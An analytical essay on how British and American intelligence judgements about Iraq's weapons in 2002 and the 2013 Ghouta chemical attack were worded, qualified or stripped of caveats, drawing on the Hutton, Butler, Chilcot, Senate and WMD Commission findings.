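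The drafters never raised the 45-minute figure, and by dropping the 20-minute one they even made the Iraqis look slower. But they changed "could" to "are able to", and "munitions" to "weapons" and then to "WMD", a term that also covers nuclear bombs. The published dossier contained four versions of the claim, which a reader could take as a report, a judgement or a fact, depending on the page.

The Hutton Inquiry obtained the correspondence behind one of these changes. On 17 September Campbell told Scarlett that "may" in the main text was weaker than the wording in the summary. Scarlett replied that the language had been "tightened". Campbell was right that the two passages were inconsistent, but Scarlett's team could have fixed this by softening the summary instead.

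On the morning of publication, a speaker on BBC radio picked out two claims suited to tabloid headlines, the 45-minute claim and the claim that Iraqi missiles could reach the British bases in Cyprus. Some newspapers then applied the 45-minute claim to ballistic missiles. Blair, who had signed the dossier's foreword, later said he had not known until after the war that the report should have been read as referring to battlefield weapons. The missing explanation had therefore left him, too, unaware of what the claim meant.

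The Foreign Affairs Committee thought the 45-minute claim did not deserve its prominence because it came from a single, uncorroborated source. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that the JIC should not have used the report without stating what it was believed to refer to. The second criticism is better, because another informant repeating the same vague claim would not have made it clearer. One witness to the Privy Counsellors suggested writing that a source "has claimed some weapons may be deployable" within 45 minutes, and adding that the type of weapon and the circumstances were unclear.

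SIS later doubted one link in the chain of informants, and the Iraq Inquiry counts the report among the intelligence withdrawn after the war. In July 2004 a senior official called the problem "objectively minor, but presentationally very awkward", and it was minor in military terms.

### The report that the specialists could not see

Dr Brian Jones ran the DIS branch that analysed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He returned from leave on 18 September, six days before publication, to find his staff worried about the dossier, and the next day he sent his managers a memorandum. He was concerned that the 45-minute report was vague and that the drafters sounded too certain about Iraq's production of chemical agents. His branch had seen no intelligence that it believed "shows" Iraq had produced them since 1998, "although our judgement is that it has probably done so".

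Jones, then, thought the conclusion was probably true. He objected to telling readers that intelligence had established something his analysts had inferred. His branch was content to keep the 45-minute claim but wanted "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge", according to Lord Hutton's finding, as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry.

His managers told him that another report, which he could not see, justified the firm language on chemical weapons. SIS had issued it on 11 September, two days after the JIC's assessment. According to the report, Iraq had accelerated its production of chemical and biological agents and was building more facilities. The report came from what SIS called "a new source on trial". SIS hoped the source would soon supply much more, and to protect him it sent the report to only a few senior readers.

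SIS's own technical experts had given the report a preliminary look. But the Committee of Privy Counsellors found that the few people in British intelligence who could make a rounded technical judgement were in Jones's branch, and they were not on the list of those allowed to read it. Jones therefore could not test the argument that rested on it. His managers could read the report but lacked his expertise, and the JIC had no reason to know that the specialists had been bypassed. The committee accepted that senior officials may sometimes overrule experts on a point of detail, but it did not think this was such a case. It found no obstacle to showing the report to a few DIS experts that could not be overcome, and concluded that Jones had been right on both points.

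A second report from the same source arrived on 23 September, the day before publication. According to War on the Rocks, it described nerve agents loaded into containers that included "linked hollow glass spheres", the kind of detail Jones's branch was responsible for checking. By December SIS had acknowledged that the source might be unreliable. It withdrew both reports in July 2003. When its officers interviewed the supposed sub-source after the war, he denied having supplied the information. The Iraq Inquiry said SIS had a responsibility to tell its main readers promptly when such doubts arose.

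### Judgements written for soldiers

The JIC's assessment of 9 September examined how Iraq might use chemical or biological weapons if attacked. The JIC had written it to help military planners, who have good reason to prepare for the worst because a soldier who needs a protective suit and has none may die, while carrying an unneeded one does little harm. The Committee of Privy Counsellors therefore thought it reasonable to accept a lower standard of proof in such papers, provided that the JIC stated that it had done this and later writers repeated the warning.

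The public was weighing a different question, whether Iraq was dangerous enough to justify stronger action. The committee found that the drafters had shortened these precautionary judgements for the dossier, running points together and dropping caveats. The assessment had said "Intelligence remains limited" and warned that much of the paper rested on judgement. The dossier said that intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but gave "a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities".

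The JIC had been blunter about the gaps in its intelligence earlier in the year. In March it had called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons and missiles "sporadic and patchy", and in August it had admitted to knowing little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998. The dossier instead said that the need to protect sources limited the detail the government could publish, which could easily lead readers to suppose that the government was holding back better evidence.

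The drafters also left out the JIC's caveats about individual programmes. In March, the JIC had written that "although there is very little intelligence", it still judged that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear weapons programme. The drafters wrote that Iraq "continues to work on developing nuclear weapons". The JIC had also noted that making the nerve agents sarin and VX would depend heavily on hidden stocks of precursor chemicals. The drafters listed both agents among those Iraq could produce, without mentioning this dependence.

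The new evidence behind the assessment of 9 September was thin. It consisted of four reports from three sources:

- The first collected the statements of several senior Iraqis, most of whom assumed that Iraq had chemical weapons without knowing it directly.
- The second and third came from a man relaying "common knowledge" in his circle, and the later of his two reports repeated much of the earlier one.
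- The fourth supposedly confirmed what an informant later known as Curveball had said about mobile biological laboratories. The committee thought "complementary" would have been a more accurate word than "confirming".

One of the four also suggested that most of Iraq's leaders were not convinced they could use chemical and biological weapons. The JIC did not mention this, "even if only to dismiss it".

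Butler's committee concluded that the drafters had taken their judgements to the "outer limits" of what the intelligence could support, but not beyond. An official could have defended each sentence by pointing to a JIC judgement. The problem was the combined effect of so many sentences at the limit without the JIC's warnings. The JIC had made those warnings easier to omit by putting them in the body of its papers and not in the key judgements, so anyone working from the front page would have missed them. Blair then told the House of Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". In March officials had advised ministers that the intelligence was not robust enough to prove large-scale Iraqi breaches to the UN Security Council.

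### Three inquiries and two defences

Lord Hutton investigated the death of David Kelly, a weapons expert who killed himself in July 2003 after a row over a BBC report that the government had "sexed up" the dossier. The historian Peter Hennessy wrote in a British Academy essay that Hutton had assessed charges as a judge does, while Butler's team had worked more like contemporary historians. Hutton rejected the charge that the dossier had been deliberately embellished, but thought Scarlett might have been "subconsciously influenced" by Downing Street's suggestions about the wording. The UK Government also pointed to a parliamentary finding that the whole JIC had endorsed the text.

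Hutton correctly noted that senior intelligence officials had considered Jones's concerns and had not acted on them. Their answer, however, relied partly on a report that SIS had withdrawn six months before Hutton published his findings. Butler's committee agreed with Hutton about good faith but called the loss of the JIC's warnings "a serious weakness". It added that naming the JIC as the author had placed more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.

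Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry was the most critical of the three. It too found no evidence that Downing Street had improperly influenced the text, but it concluded that the judgements were presented with unjustified certainty. Blair had written in his foreword that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The inquiry thought the JIC should have told him that the intelligence did not establish this. The inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* includes the lesson that such phrases can rarely describe "inferential judgements relying on intelligence". The inquiry also criticised the drafters for writing that Iraq could have a nuclear bomb in a year or two if foreign suppliers provided the essential material, without addressing how feasible that was. PHIA now discourages conditional sentences of this kind.

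Scarlett told Hutton that he had wanted the public to see the assessment the Prime Minister was already receiving. He said the dossier was in no sense "designed to make a case for anything". The Committee of Privy Counsellors called the JIC's motives commendable and accepted that strenuous efforts had kept each statement within the JIC's judgements. But Straw told the same committee that one purpose was to "make a case for the world to recognise the importance of the issue". Scarlett's defence is also weak on its own terms, because the assessment the Prime Minister received had included the warnings that the dossier left out.

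Dearlove's defence to Butler's committee was mostly about resources. SIS had tightened its checks on sources between 1999 and 2001, but could not apply them to every case at once. It was short of experienced officers, and from mid-2002 it was under pressure to produce more on Iraq. He pointed out that the checks had worked for two other main sources, who were still considered reliable. The committee observed that their reports had been less alarming than the rest. Dearlove had also briefed Blair about the new source on 12 September, and said he had told him the source was unproven.

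This fairly answers the suggestion that SIS oversold its source to the Prime Minister, but it does not explain why Jones's branch was kept out. Two witnesses told the committee about another weakness. In the 1990s SIS had merged the officers who checked reports into the teams that produced them, so a checker answered to a team leader who needed results. Dearlove replied that the merger was meant to make team leaders as responsible for accuracy as for operations.

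The committee blamed urgency for part of the trouble, since SIS had given an untried agent more credence than it normally would. The deadline also left Jones less than a week to object. But it is a poor excuse for the missing caveats, because the drafters already had them and could have included one as short as "Intelligence remains limited".

### A box beside the key judgements

Butler's committee recommended that the JIC state any significant limitations in the intelligence alongside its key judgements. In its March 2005 reply to the committee, the government announced that JIC papers now carried an "Assessment Base" box describing the extent and depth of the secret intelligence and other information behind them. This let readers see the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence without searching the text. If the JIC could not agree, its chairman would record the dissent on the face of the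 paper, which had not previously been the practice.

A box of this kind would have helped convey the "sporadic and patchy" caveat. It would have done less for the 45-minute claim, where readers needed an explanation of one sentence. The withheld report might even have made the box more misleading, since a drafter who trusted the new source would have listed him as a strength. To address the withholding of reports, the government relied on a separate procedure that let agencies distribute sensitive reports more widely when necessary. It also promised to keep its own case separate from the JIC's assessment in any future publication.

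The JIC was already using the box in December 2004, when it reviewed its old judgements on Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry records that JIC members wanted to use the box to highlight the "limited, fragmentary nature of the intelligence" and SIS's withdrawal of much of the reporting on chemical and biological weapons. They also wanted to point out in the paper that many of their judgements would have been reasonable at the time even without the withdrawn reports.

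## The American estimate on Iraq's weapons, October 2002

While British officials were drafting their dossier, the US Congress was preparing to vote on authorising war with Iraq. Several senators noticed that the American agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and asked for one. The agencies produced it in about three weeks, and almost all of its main judgements were wrong.

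Two groups of investigators later questioned the analysts and read their files. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence collected the analysts' complaints about the timetable in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of its July 2004 report. President George W. Bush had asked the WMD Commission to explain why the agencies were so wrong, and it published its *Case Study* in 2005. The deadline explains much less of the failure than one might expect.

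### Three weeks

On 9 September Senator Richard Durbin wrote to George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, asking for a coordinated estimate and an unclassified summary for the public. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, wrote the next day. Dianne Feinstein asked the President for an estimate on 13 September, and Carl Levin told Tenet on 17 September that one was "imperative". At a hearing that day Richard Lugar complained that the President didn't have an estimate either, and Tenet replied that he saw the President six mornings a week.

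Senator Levin asked the intelligence agencies to cover Iraq's weapons stocks and factories, its military doctrine, its links with terrorism and the chance that Saddam Hussein would use the weapons against America. The agencies had last produced a thorough joint paper on Iraq's weapons programmes in December 2000.

The official in charge of the NIE testified that he had started work as soon as he heard of Graham's letter, and that estimates normally take months. He and his colleagues were aiming for 1 October. One of his superiors told Senate staff that the CIA's congressional office had agreed this date with the committee, but neither has a document showing this.

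The drafters took much of the text from papers the agencies had already approved, and the agencies' representatives then met for two days to settle it. An analyst from the Department of Energy (DOE) told the Senate committee that this process usually took four to six months, with "several meetings and a little bit of blood on the floor". The finished estimate was 93 pages long. On 4 October, a week before the vote, the CIA published an unclassified version, usually called the white paper.

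### Losing the words "we judge"

The key judgements of the NIE, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), open with a sentence properly labelled as a judgement: "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The next sentence begins "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", with no such label.

The analysts responsible for that claim had not meant it to be so definite. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee that the sentence should have reflected caveats in the body of the estimate, and that "we assess that Baghdad has" would have been more accurate. A CIA chemical weapons analyst would have been more comfortable with "we judge that". An analyst from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) said the agencies had failed to coordinate the key judgements properly, which particularly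 worried him because many readers read only that section.

Members of Congress who read the classified version carefully could still have worked out that the claim was an inference. A box at the end of the key judgements, reproduced in the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, listed Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons among the judgements in which the agencies had high confidence. Yet the agencies also acknowledged in the key judgements that they had "little specific information on Iraq's CW [chemical weapons] stockpile". The two statements are hard to reconcile. But ICD 203 first required confidence levels five years later, and in 2002 a writer could use "high" to mean little more than that everybody felt sure.

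The public version omitted both the box and the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the two documents and found that the public version had dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five findings.

| NIE key judgements | White paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its WMD programmes | "Iraq has continued" them |
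| "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" | The same words |
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the four agents |
| "We judge that all key aspects" of the biological programme are active | "All key aspects" are active |
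| "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |

Only the sentence about possessing weapons stayed the same in the public version. The body of the classified estimate labelled it as a judgment, but the front pages had already dropped that label, so the CIA did not have to remove it for the public. The line about hidden programmes changed most, from a description in the NIE of how little the agencies could see to a public statement about what Iraq was doing.

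The white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), also made bolder claims on its front page than in its discussion section. There, the CIA wrote that gaps in Iraq's accounts and its production capabilities "strongly suggest" a stockpile of chemical agents. It added that Iraq could quickly convert vaccine plants to make biological agents and "already may have done so". Both phrases mark inferences from missing records and dual-use factories, much like Tony Blair's point about weapons "unaccounted for". The section also kept the admission of ignorance, but said that specific information on many aspects of the programmes "is yet to be uncovered", which presupposes that there was something to uncover.

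The white paper omitted almost all the dissent in the NIE, generally using "most analysts" where the NIE had set out the objections of named agencies. It stated that most analysts thought an Iraqi drone was probably meant to deliver biological agents. In the NIE, the Air Force's intelligence director had formally disagreed, arguing that such a small aircraft was probably for reconnaissance. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the Senate committee later found that most analysts believed the drones were for conventional missions.

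In *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, dated 7 October, Tenet attributed some of the omissions to the CIA's wish not to show Saddam its capabilities and shortcomings, or how it expected him to act. This could justify leaving out the agencies' low confidence in their ability to predict when he would use his weapons, but not deleting "we judge", which protects no source. The Carnegie Endowment found that some changes made the threat look greater and others made it look smaller. The CIA added a suggestion that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland, but left out an alarming line about genetically engineered agents.

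The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* reports that a draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, two months before the senators asked for an estimate. If the CIA updated that draft instead of summarising the NIE, some of the missing labels may have been absent from the start. The CIA would still have needed to check the white paper against the NIE before publishing it. Outsiders couldn't do so, because the government had officially declassified only 14 of the NIE's 93 pages by April 2006, according to the National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006). The Black Vault's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* dates a much fuller release to January 2015.

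### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. After a shipment was seized abroad, they had samples to measure. The agencies agreed on the alloy and the dimensions but disagreed about what Iraq wanted the tubes for.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor. The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for rotors and that Iraq had therefore restarted its enrichment programme. DOE, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be bodies for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre Iraqi artillery rocket. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the experts on conventional weapons, told the CIA that the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in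 its conclusion.

The Army's experts made an error they could have avoided by checking available information. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used this alloy in its Nasser 81 rockets, and the tubes it was now buying had exactly the same dimensions as those in the rockets. DOE had circulated the measurements in August 2001, but the Center's two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they hadn't known the measurements. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA rejected the suggestion in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

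DOE's Oak Ridge laboratory found that the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq would need between 10,000 and 14,000 centrifuges to make material for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000. DOE pointed out that no country building a secret bomb had ever run that many. Analysts at INR also thought that the quantity, and Iraq's unusual carelessness about keeping the purchases secret, suggested the tubes were for rockets.

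The NIE cited other details that supported the nuclear theory weakly or not at all. The drafters considered a price of up to $17.50 a tube high and took it as a sign that the purchase was important, but an American manufacturer quoted DOE $19.27 for tubes with looser tolerances. The NIE also reported that a contractor had spun one tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, though the drafters acknowledged that this was only a rough indication. Further tests in January 2003 at first seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA challenged the method, and the contractors issued a correction, which DOE rejected.

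The key judgement on the tubes included an inference in its description of the evidence. According to the judgement, most agencies believed that Saddam's "personal interest" and Iraq's "aggressive attempts to obtain high-strength aluminum tubes for centrifuge rotors" were compelling evidence of a revived enrichment programme. Iraq's attempts to buy tubes had been observed, but whether the tubes were for centrifuge rotors was in dispute, so accepting the description meant accepting most of the conclusion. The claim about Saddam's interest rested on a single report from a foreign intelligence service that he was "closely following" the purchase, and two CIA officers who had been at the meeting remembered the conversation differently.

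In other respects, the passage on the tubes was the best-labelled part of the estimate. "Most agencies believe" marked the sentence as a judgement, DOE's objection followed in brackets, and INR's longer dissent came at the end of the key judgements. One DOE analyst told the Senate committee that the passage was fair because it included his department's position. A member of Congress could see who disagreed and why, but the majority's judgement was still wrong.

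DOE denied that the tubes were for centrifuges but, oddly, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing other purchases, activity at suspect sites, the reassembly of scientists and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The WMD Commission found none of this persuasive. The uranium claim came mainly from a foreign intelligence service's reports of a deal with Niger. A CIA nuclear analyst later wished that somebody had added a caveat to the NIE's statement that Iraq was "vigorously" pursuing uranium. INR called the claim "highly dubious", but its remark appeared on page 84, sixty pages after the claim.

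The reports turned out to be based on forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. An Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October, too late for the NIE. The CIA did not examine them properly for months. International inspectors recognised the forgery as soon as they received the documents, and the CIA recalled its reports in April 2003.

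### One engineer and nearly a hundred reports

In earlier estimates, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. By October 2002 they had high confidence that it did. The WMD Commission attributed the change largely to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. He claimed that one of these facilities had been producing agents as early as 1997.

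The foreign service would not let the Americans question him directly, so it was better placed than they were to validate him. It passed its debriefings to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose human intelligence branch sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The commission said the DIA's collectors had abdicated their responsibility to vet him, while CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed.

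The large number of reports probably helped him. The commission noticed a similar effect in the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, where repeated items on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source.

None of this was visible in the key judgements. They state that "Baghdad has mobile facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW agents", and that within three to six months these could probably make as much agent as Iraq had made in all the years before the 1991 Gulf War. That estimate was calculated from one informant's description of the equipment. The white paper, as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, omits "probably" and states that the facilities "can exceed the production rates Iraq had prior to the Gulf war".

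The NIE treated smallpox similarly. In December 2001 the agencies had judged that there was an even chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme, "although credible evidence is limited", and had rated their information as poor. The NIE's key judgements repeated the even chance but omitted the warning. Even odds can express near-total ignorance, as with the two unknown boxers, but a reader told of a 50 per cent chance that Iraq's weapons programme includes smallpox is unlikely to take it that way.

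Curveball had made it up. Officials began to question his credibility around the time the NIE appeared, and after the war his story collapsed.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons, collected documents and interviewed the scientists and officials who would have been involved. The WMD Commission compared the Survey Group's findings with the NIE.

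| Subject | NIE, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most agencies: programme under reconstruction (moderate confidence) | No attempt to restore the capability after 1991 |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies: for centrifuges | Best explained by 81-millimetre rockets |
| Uranium from abroad | Iraq "vigorously trying to procure" it | No evidence of any attempt after 1991; Iraq apparently turned down one offer |
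| Biological weapons | Iraq has them (high confidence) | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its remaining bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992 |
| Mobile biological facilities | Iraq has them | No evidence of them |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq has them (high confidence); probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | No substantial stockpile and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
| Long-range missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed UN limits (high confidence) | Correct |

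The estimate's confidence levels did not indicate which judgements were accurate. It assigned high confidence to the judgement that Iraq had missiles, which was right, and to the judgement that it had chemical and biological weapons, which was wrong. It assigned only moderate confidence to the nuclear judgement, which was also wrong.

The Survey Group found some facts about the tubes that did not fit the rocket explanation neatly. Iraq's rocket programme had previously used tubes made to looser specifications, and shortly before the war it was accepting lower-quality ones from its own factories. The CIA had therefore reasonably asked why Iraq would pay for such precision. The reason, as far as the Survey Group could establish, was mostly office politics. Engineers working for a harsh and impatient boss had tightened the specifications in the hope of fixing inaccurate rockets, without taking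 time to find the fault, and some wanted to look effective. Before this was known, DOE had said that inexperienced engineers often over-specify when copying a design.

The commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting that Iraq still had weapons. Saddam had used chemical weapons and had lied to inspectors and obstructed them, and only a handful of his advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop weapons work. The commission thought that better work would have made the agencies "less wrong" and more candid about how little they knew.

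### Would more time have helped?

Analysts from four agencies told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence how quickly the estimate was written, and many thought the rush had damaged it. A CIA chemical weapons analyst would have liked to read the draft again after every agency had made its changes. The CIA analyst who regretted that the statement about uranium had no caveat partly blamed the rush. An INR analyst disagreed with the judgement on the drones but had not joined the Air Force's footnote, which he told committee staff was "probably an example of the speed of the process".

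But most of the analysts also said their basic conclusions would have stayed the same. In Conclusion 89, the committee accepted that more time might have let analysts correct some minor inaccuracies, but it did not believe that lack of time had caused any of the fundamental flaws.

The committee had a stake in this question because its own members had requested the estimate on short notice. In Conclusion 88, it blamed the agencies for the late start, saying they should have begun before anyone asked. However, the WMD Commission, which had set no deadline, reached much the same view. It allowed that time pressure "may have hampered" the review of the NIE but called the nuclear error above all a failure of analysis.

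Another three months would have helped only if somebody had used them to make the checks that the agencies had already neglected or refused. By October 2002 the agencies had been arguing about the aluminum tubes for a year and a half, and the rocket's measurements had been available for more than a year. Curveball's first reports were nearly three years old. The analysts did not quickly change their minds after the deadline either. The CIA stood by its view of the tubes through the tests of January 2003, and by March 2005 it had still not published a reassessment, although its analysts had come to agree that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

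One DOE analyst made the best case that more time would have helped. He thought the agencies might then have laid out the evidence that contradicted each other's claims. At a longer meeting, the Army's experts could have been shown the rocket's measurements. This probably would not have persuaded the CIA, which by then was ready to explain any evidence that the tubes were for rockets as an Iraqi "cover story".

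The WMD Commission thought that this habit of mind went back to 1991. Before the Gulf War, American analysts had estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Afterwards inspectors discovered a large hidden programme, much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. The analysts did not want to be fooled again. Their working hypothesis that Iraq was probably still hiding weapons was reasonable, but over the years it became a presumption. They began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and took contrary evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them. As late as December 2000 they had seen no major steps towards a new nuclear programme. The tubes turned up three months later and seemed to be the evidence everyone had been waiting for.

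Others have suspected that politics influenced the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Patterns* (2004) found the assessments before 2002 generally cautious and accurate, and argued that poor analysis alone could not explain such an abrupt change. Both investigations looked for political pressure on the analysts and reported none. According to Kerr, three Democratic senators disagreed, citing officials' public statements and repeated requests for revised judgements. Politics alone does not easily explain the timing, because the biological judgement started to shift in 2000 and the nuclear one in 2001, both after new reporting. Still, a DOE analyst who denied any pressure admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". That is fairly good evidence that the political climate affected at least one agency's judgement without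 anyone giving an order.

If the analysts had been given the time they wanted and had corrected the sentence at the front of the NIE, it would have read, "We assess with high confidence that Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." This wording would have made clear that the claim was a judgement, but the claim would have been just as false. Correct labelling would not have revealed that Curveball was lying or that the Nasser 81 had the same dimensions as the tubes.

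The estimate could still have shown readers how much depended on him if the label had described the evidence. "Almost all our information on the mobile facilities comes from one engineer, whom American officers cannot question" would have taken a few seconds to write, so haste is a poor excuse for leaving it out. The commission's main complaint about the presentation was that the agencies failed to convey how thin the intelligence was under their most important judgements. The analysts' certainty seems a better explanation than haste, since people who feel sure of a conclusion have less reason to mention that it depends on one man. The presumption that caused the errors of substance probably caused some of the bad labelling too.

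John McLaughlin, acting as Director of Central Intelligence when the Senate report appeared, conceded that the key judgements needed more qualification. According to Kerr, he argued that anyone who read the NIE "from cover to cover" would find "ample material for serious debate". This is true of the tubes and the drones, because the estimate included the dissents. It is a weaker defence of the biological judgements, because the estimate did not properly explain their dependence on Curveball. The defence does not apply to what the public was told, because the public had only the white paper.

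### Powell at the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the American case to the UN Security Council. The CIA helped write the speech, and INR's analysts reviewed it. The drafters took out most of what INR objected to, but Powell still told the Council that Iraqi officials were driving "key files" around in cars to keep them from inspectors, a claim that INR had labelled "highly questionable".

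Powell had himself been trying to remove doubtful material from the speech. He still told the Council about mobile biological weapons facilities, and said that "firsthand descriptions" of them came from an Iraqi chemical engineer who was in hiding. OODA Loop later summarised a press report in which officials said that no American intelligence officer had interviewed the engineer, known as Curveball. "Firsthand" accurately described Curveball's claim, but it suggested that the Americans had heard it from him directly.

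By then, some people inside the intelligence agencies seriously doubted Curveball, but according to the WMD Commission, nobody told Powell. The speech also drew on a second informant, whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The DIA had circulated his reporting and failed to make sure analysts stopped using it, so it had also gone into the NIE. Reviewers who went through the speech line by line could question claims that looked weak, but they couldn't recognize a fabricator's report if it looked sound. The commission thought a uniform rule requiring agencies to recall or reissue such reports could have prevented the mistake.

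## The assessments of the Syrian chemical attack, August 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying a nerve agent struck Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus, and hundreds of people died. The British and American governments blamed the forces of President Bashar al-Assad and considered bombing them. On 29 August the British government published a letter from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) about who was responsible, and the House of Commons voted on military action the same day. The White House released an American assessment on 30 August.

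Iraq was on everybody's mind. HuffPost UK quoted the Prime Minister, David Cameron, telling MPs that it had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) met on 25 August to agree an assessment, and again two days later to review how confident it was that the regime was responsible. Its chairman, Jon Day, attached the key judgements to his letter, the JIC's *Syria* (2013), and noted that they were based on information available on 25 August.

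The JIC began its first key judgement by stating as a fact that a chemical attack had killed at least 350 people, though Day put "we judge" before the same number in the covering letter. The JIC then stated that it was "not possible" for the opposition to have carried out an attack on this scale. It cited the regime's record of at least 14 smaller chemical attacks and "some intelligence to suggest regime culpability" in this one. It concluded that "these factors" made it "highly likely" that the regime was responsible.

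A reader can follow this argument and so disagree with it, which a reader could hardly do with "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The JIC made plain that it was reasoning mostly from precedent and the opposition's weakness, and only partly from intelligence about the attack itself. Day called that intelligence "limited but growing". Butler's committee had wanted this kind of candour beside the key judgements.

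The second sentence conflicts with "highly likely", though. If the opposition could not possibly have done it, the regime's guilt is close to certain. The JIC was presumably less sure of the second sentence than it sounded. Day's stated reason was that the JIC had found no credible evidence that the opposition possessed chemical weapons, and the JIC acknowledged further down that several groups were trying to get them. "We judge that no opposition group could have done this" would have been more accurate.

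The JIC saw "no obvious political or military trigger" for a larger attack at that time, particularly with UN inspectors in the country. Day wrote that some intelligence suggested the regime was trying to clear the opposition from parts of Damascus, but that the JIC's high confidence did not extend to the regime's "precise motivation". The JIC thought Assad had probably delegated permission to use chemical weapons to senior commanders. It stated without qualification that a deliberate change in scale would have needed his approval.

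Because of the deadline, the JIC did not have a useful test result. Scientists at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, found traces of sarin on cloth and soil from Ghouta, but according to The Trench's *We all fall down* they could not finish the tests in time for the letter or the debate. Cameron announced the result about a week later. The JIC had written that there was "no immediate time limit" on samples, although delay would make the chain of evidence harder to prove.

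### From the letter to the motion

Ministers were less consistent in separating judgement from fact. Cameron's motion, in Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), deplored the use of chemical weapons "by the Assad regime" without indicating that the attribution was a judgement. The government's legal note, which The Independent's *UK agencies give their verdict on Damascus chemical weapons attack* presented alongside the JIC's conclusions, also treated the regime's responsibility as settled.

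Cameron was more careful when he spoke. He told the MP Glenda Jackson that there was "no 100% certainty about who is responsible" and that "you have to make a judgment", according to Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate* (2013). Some reporters lost the distinction. Astro Awani's *British parliament rejects military action in Syria* reported that he called the regime's responsibility for the attack "beyond doubt". In The Herald's *Cameron*, he applied those words to the claim that the regime had used chemical weapons, which the JIC believed it had done many times before.

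Lewis (2013), another MP, asked in *Foreign Affairs* whether members of the Intelligence and Security Committee, who were cleared for top-secret material, could see the intelligence that Day had mentioned. This was a practical answer to the secrecy problem, since the committee included both supporters and opponents of intervention.

The Commons rejected the motion by 285 votes to 272. Astro Awani reported that many MPs feared a rush to war without conclusive evidence, but honest labelling does not fully explain the defeat. Jackson, for example, had asked what evidence there was that an attack would stop the use of chemical weapons.

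### What the White House published

The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013) was longer and far more detailed. A reader can classify most of its statements as sourced fact or inference by looking at the verbs.

| Claim | How the White House presented it |
|---|---|
| Rockets left government territory about 90 minutes before the first online report of a chemical attack | Observed, by satellite |
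| Three hospitals received about 3,600 patients in under three hours | Reported by an unnamed humanitarian organisation |
| A senior official "confirmed" that the regime had used chemical weapons | Intercepted, but only paraphrased |
| Chemical weapons staff received an order to stop work that afternoon | "We have intelligence", of an unstated kind |
| Chemical weapons staff were in the suburb of Adra from 18 to 21 August | A plain fact, with no source |
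| Those staff were preparing chemical munitions | Judged: intelligence "leads us to assess" it |
| The Syrian government carried out the attack | Judged, with high confidence |
| The opposition carried out the attack | Judged "highly unlikely" |
| Frustration at failing to clear the suburbs "may have contributed" to the decision | Judged, with no probability |
| 1,429 people died, at least 426 of them children | A "preliminary" assessment, with no method |

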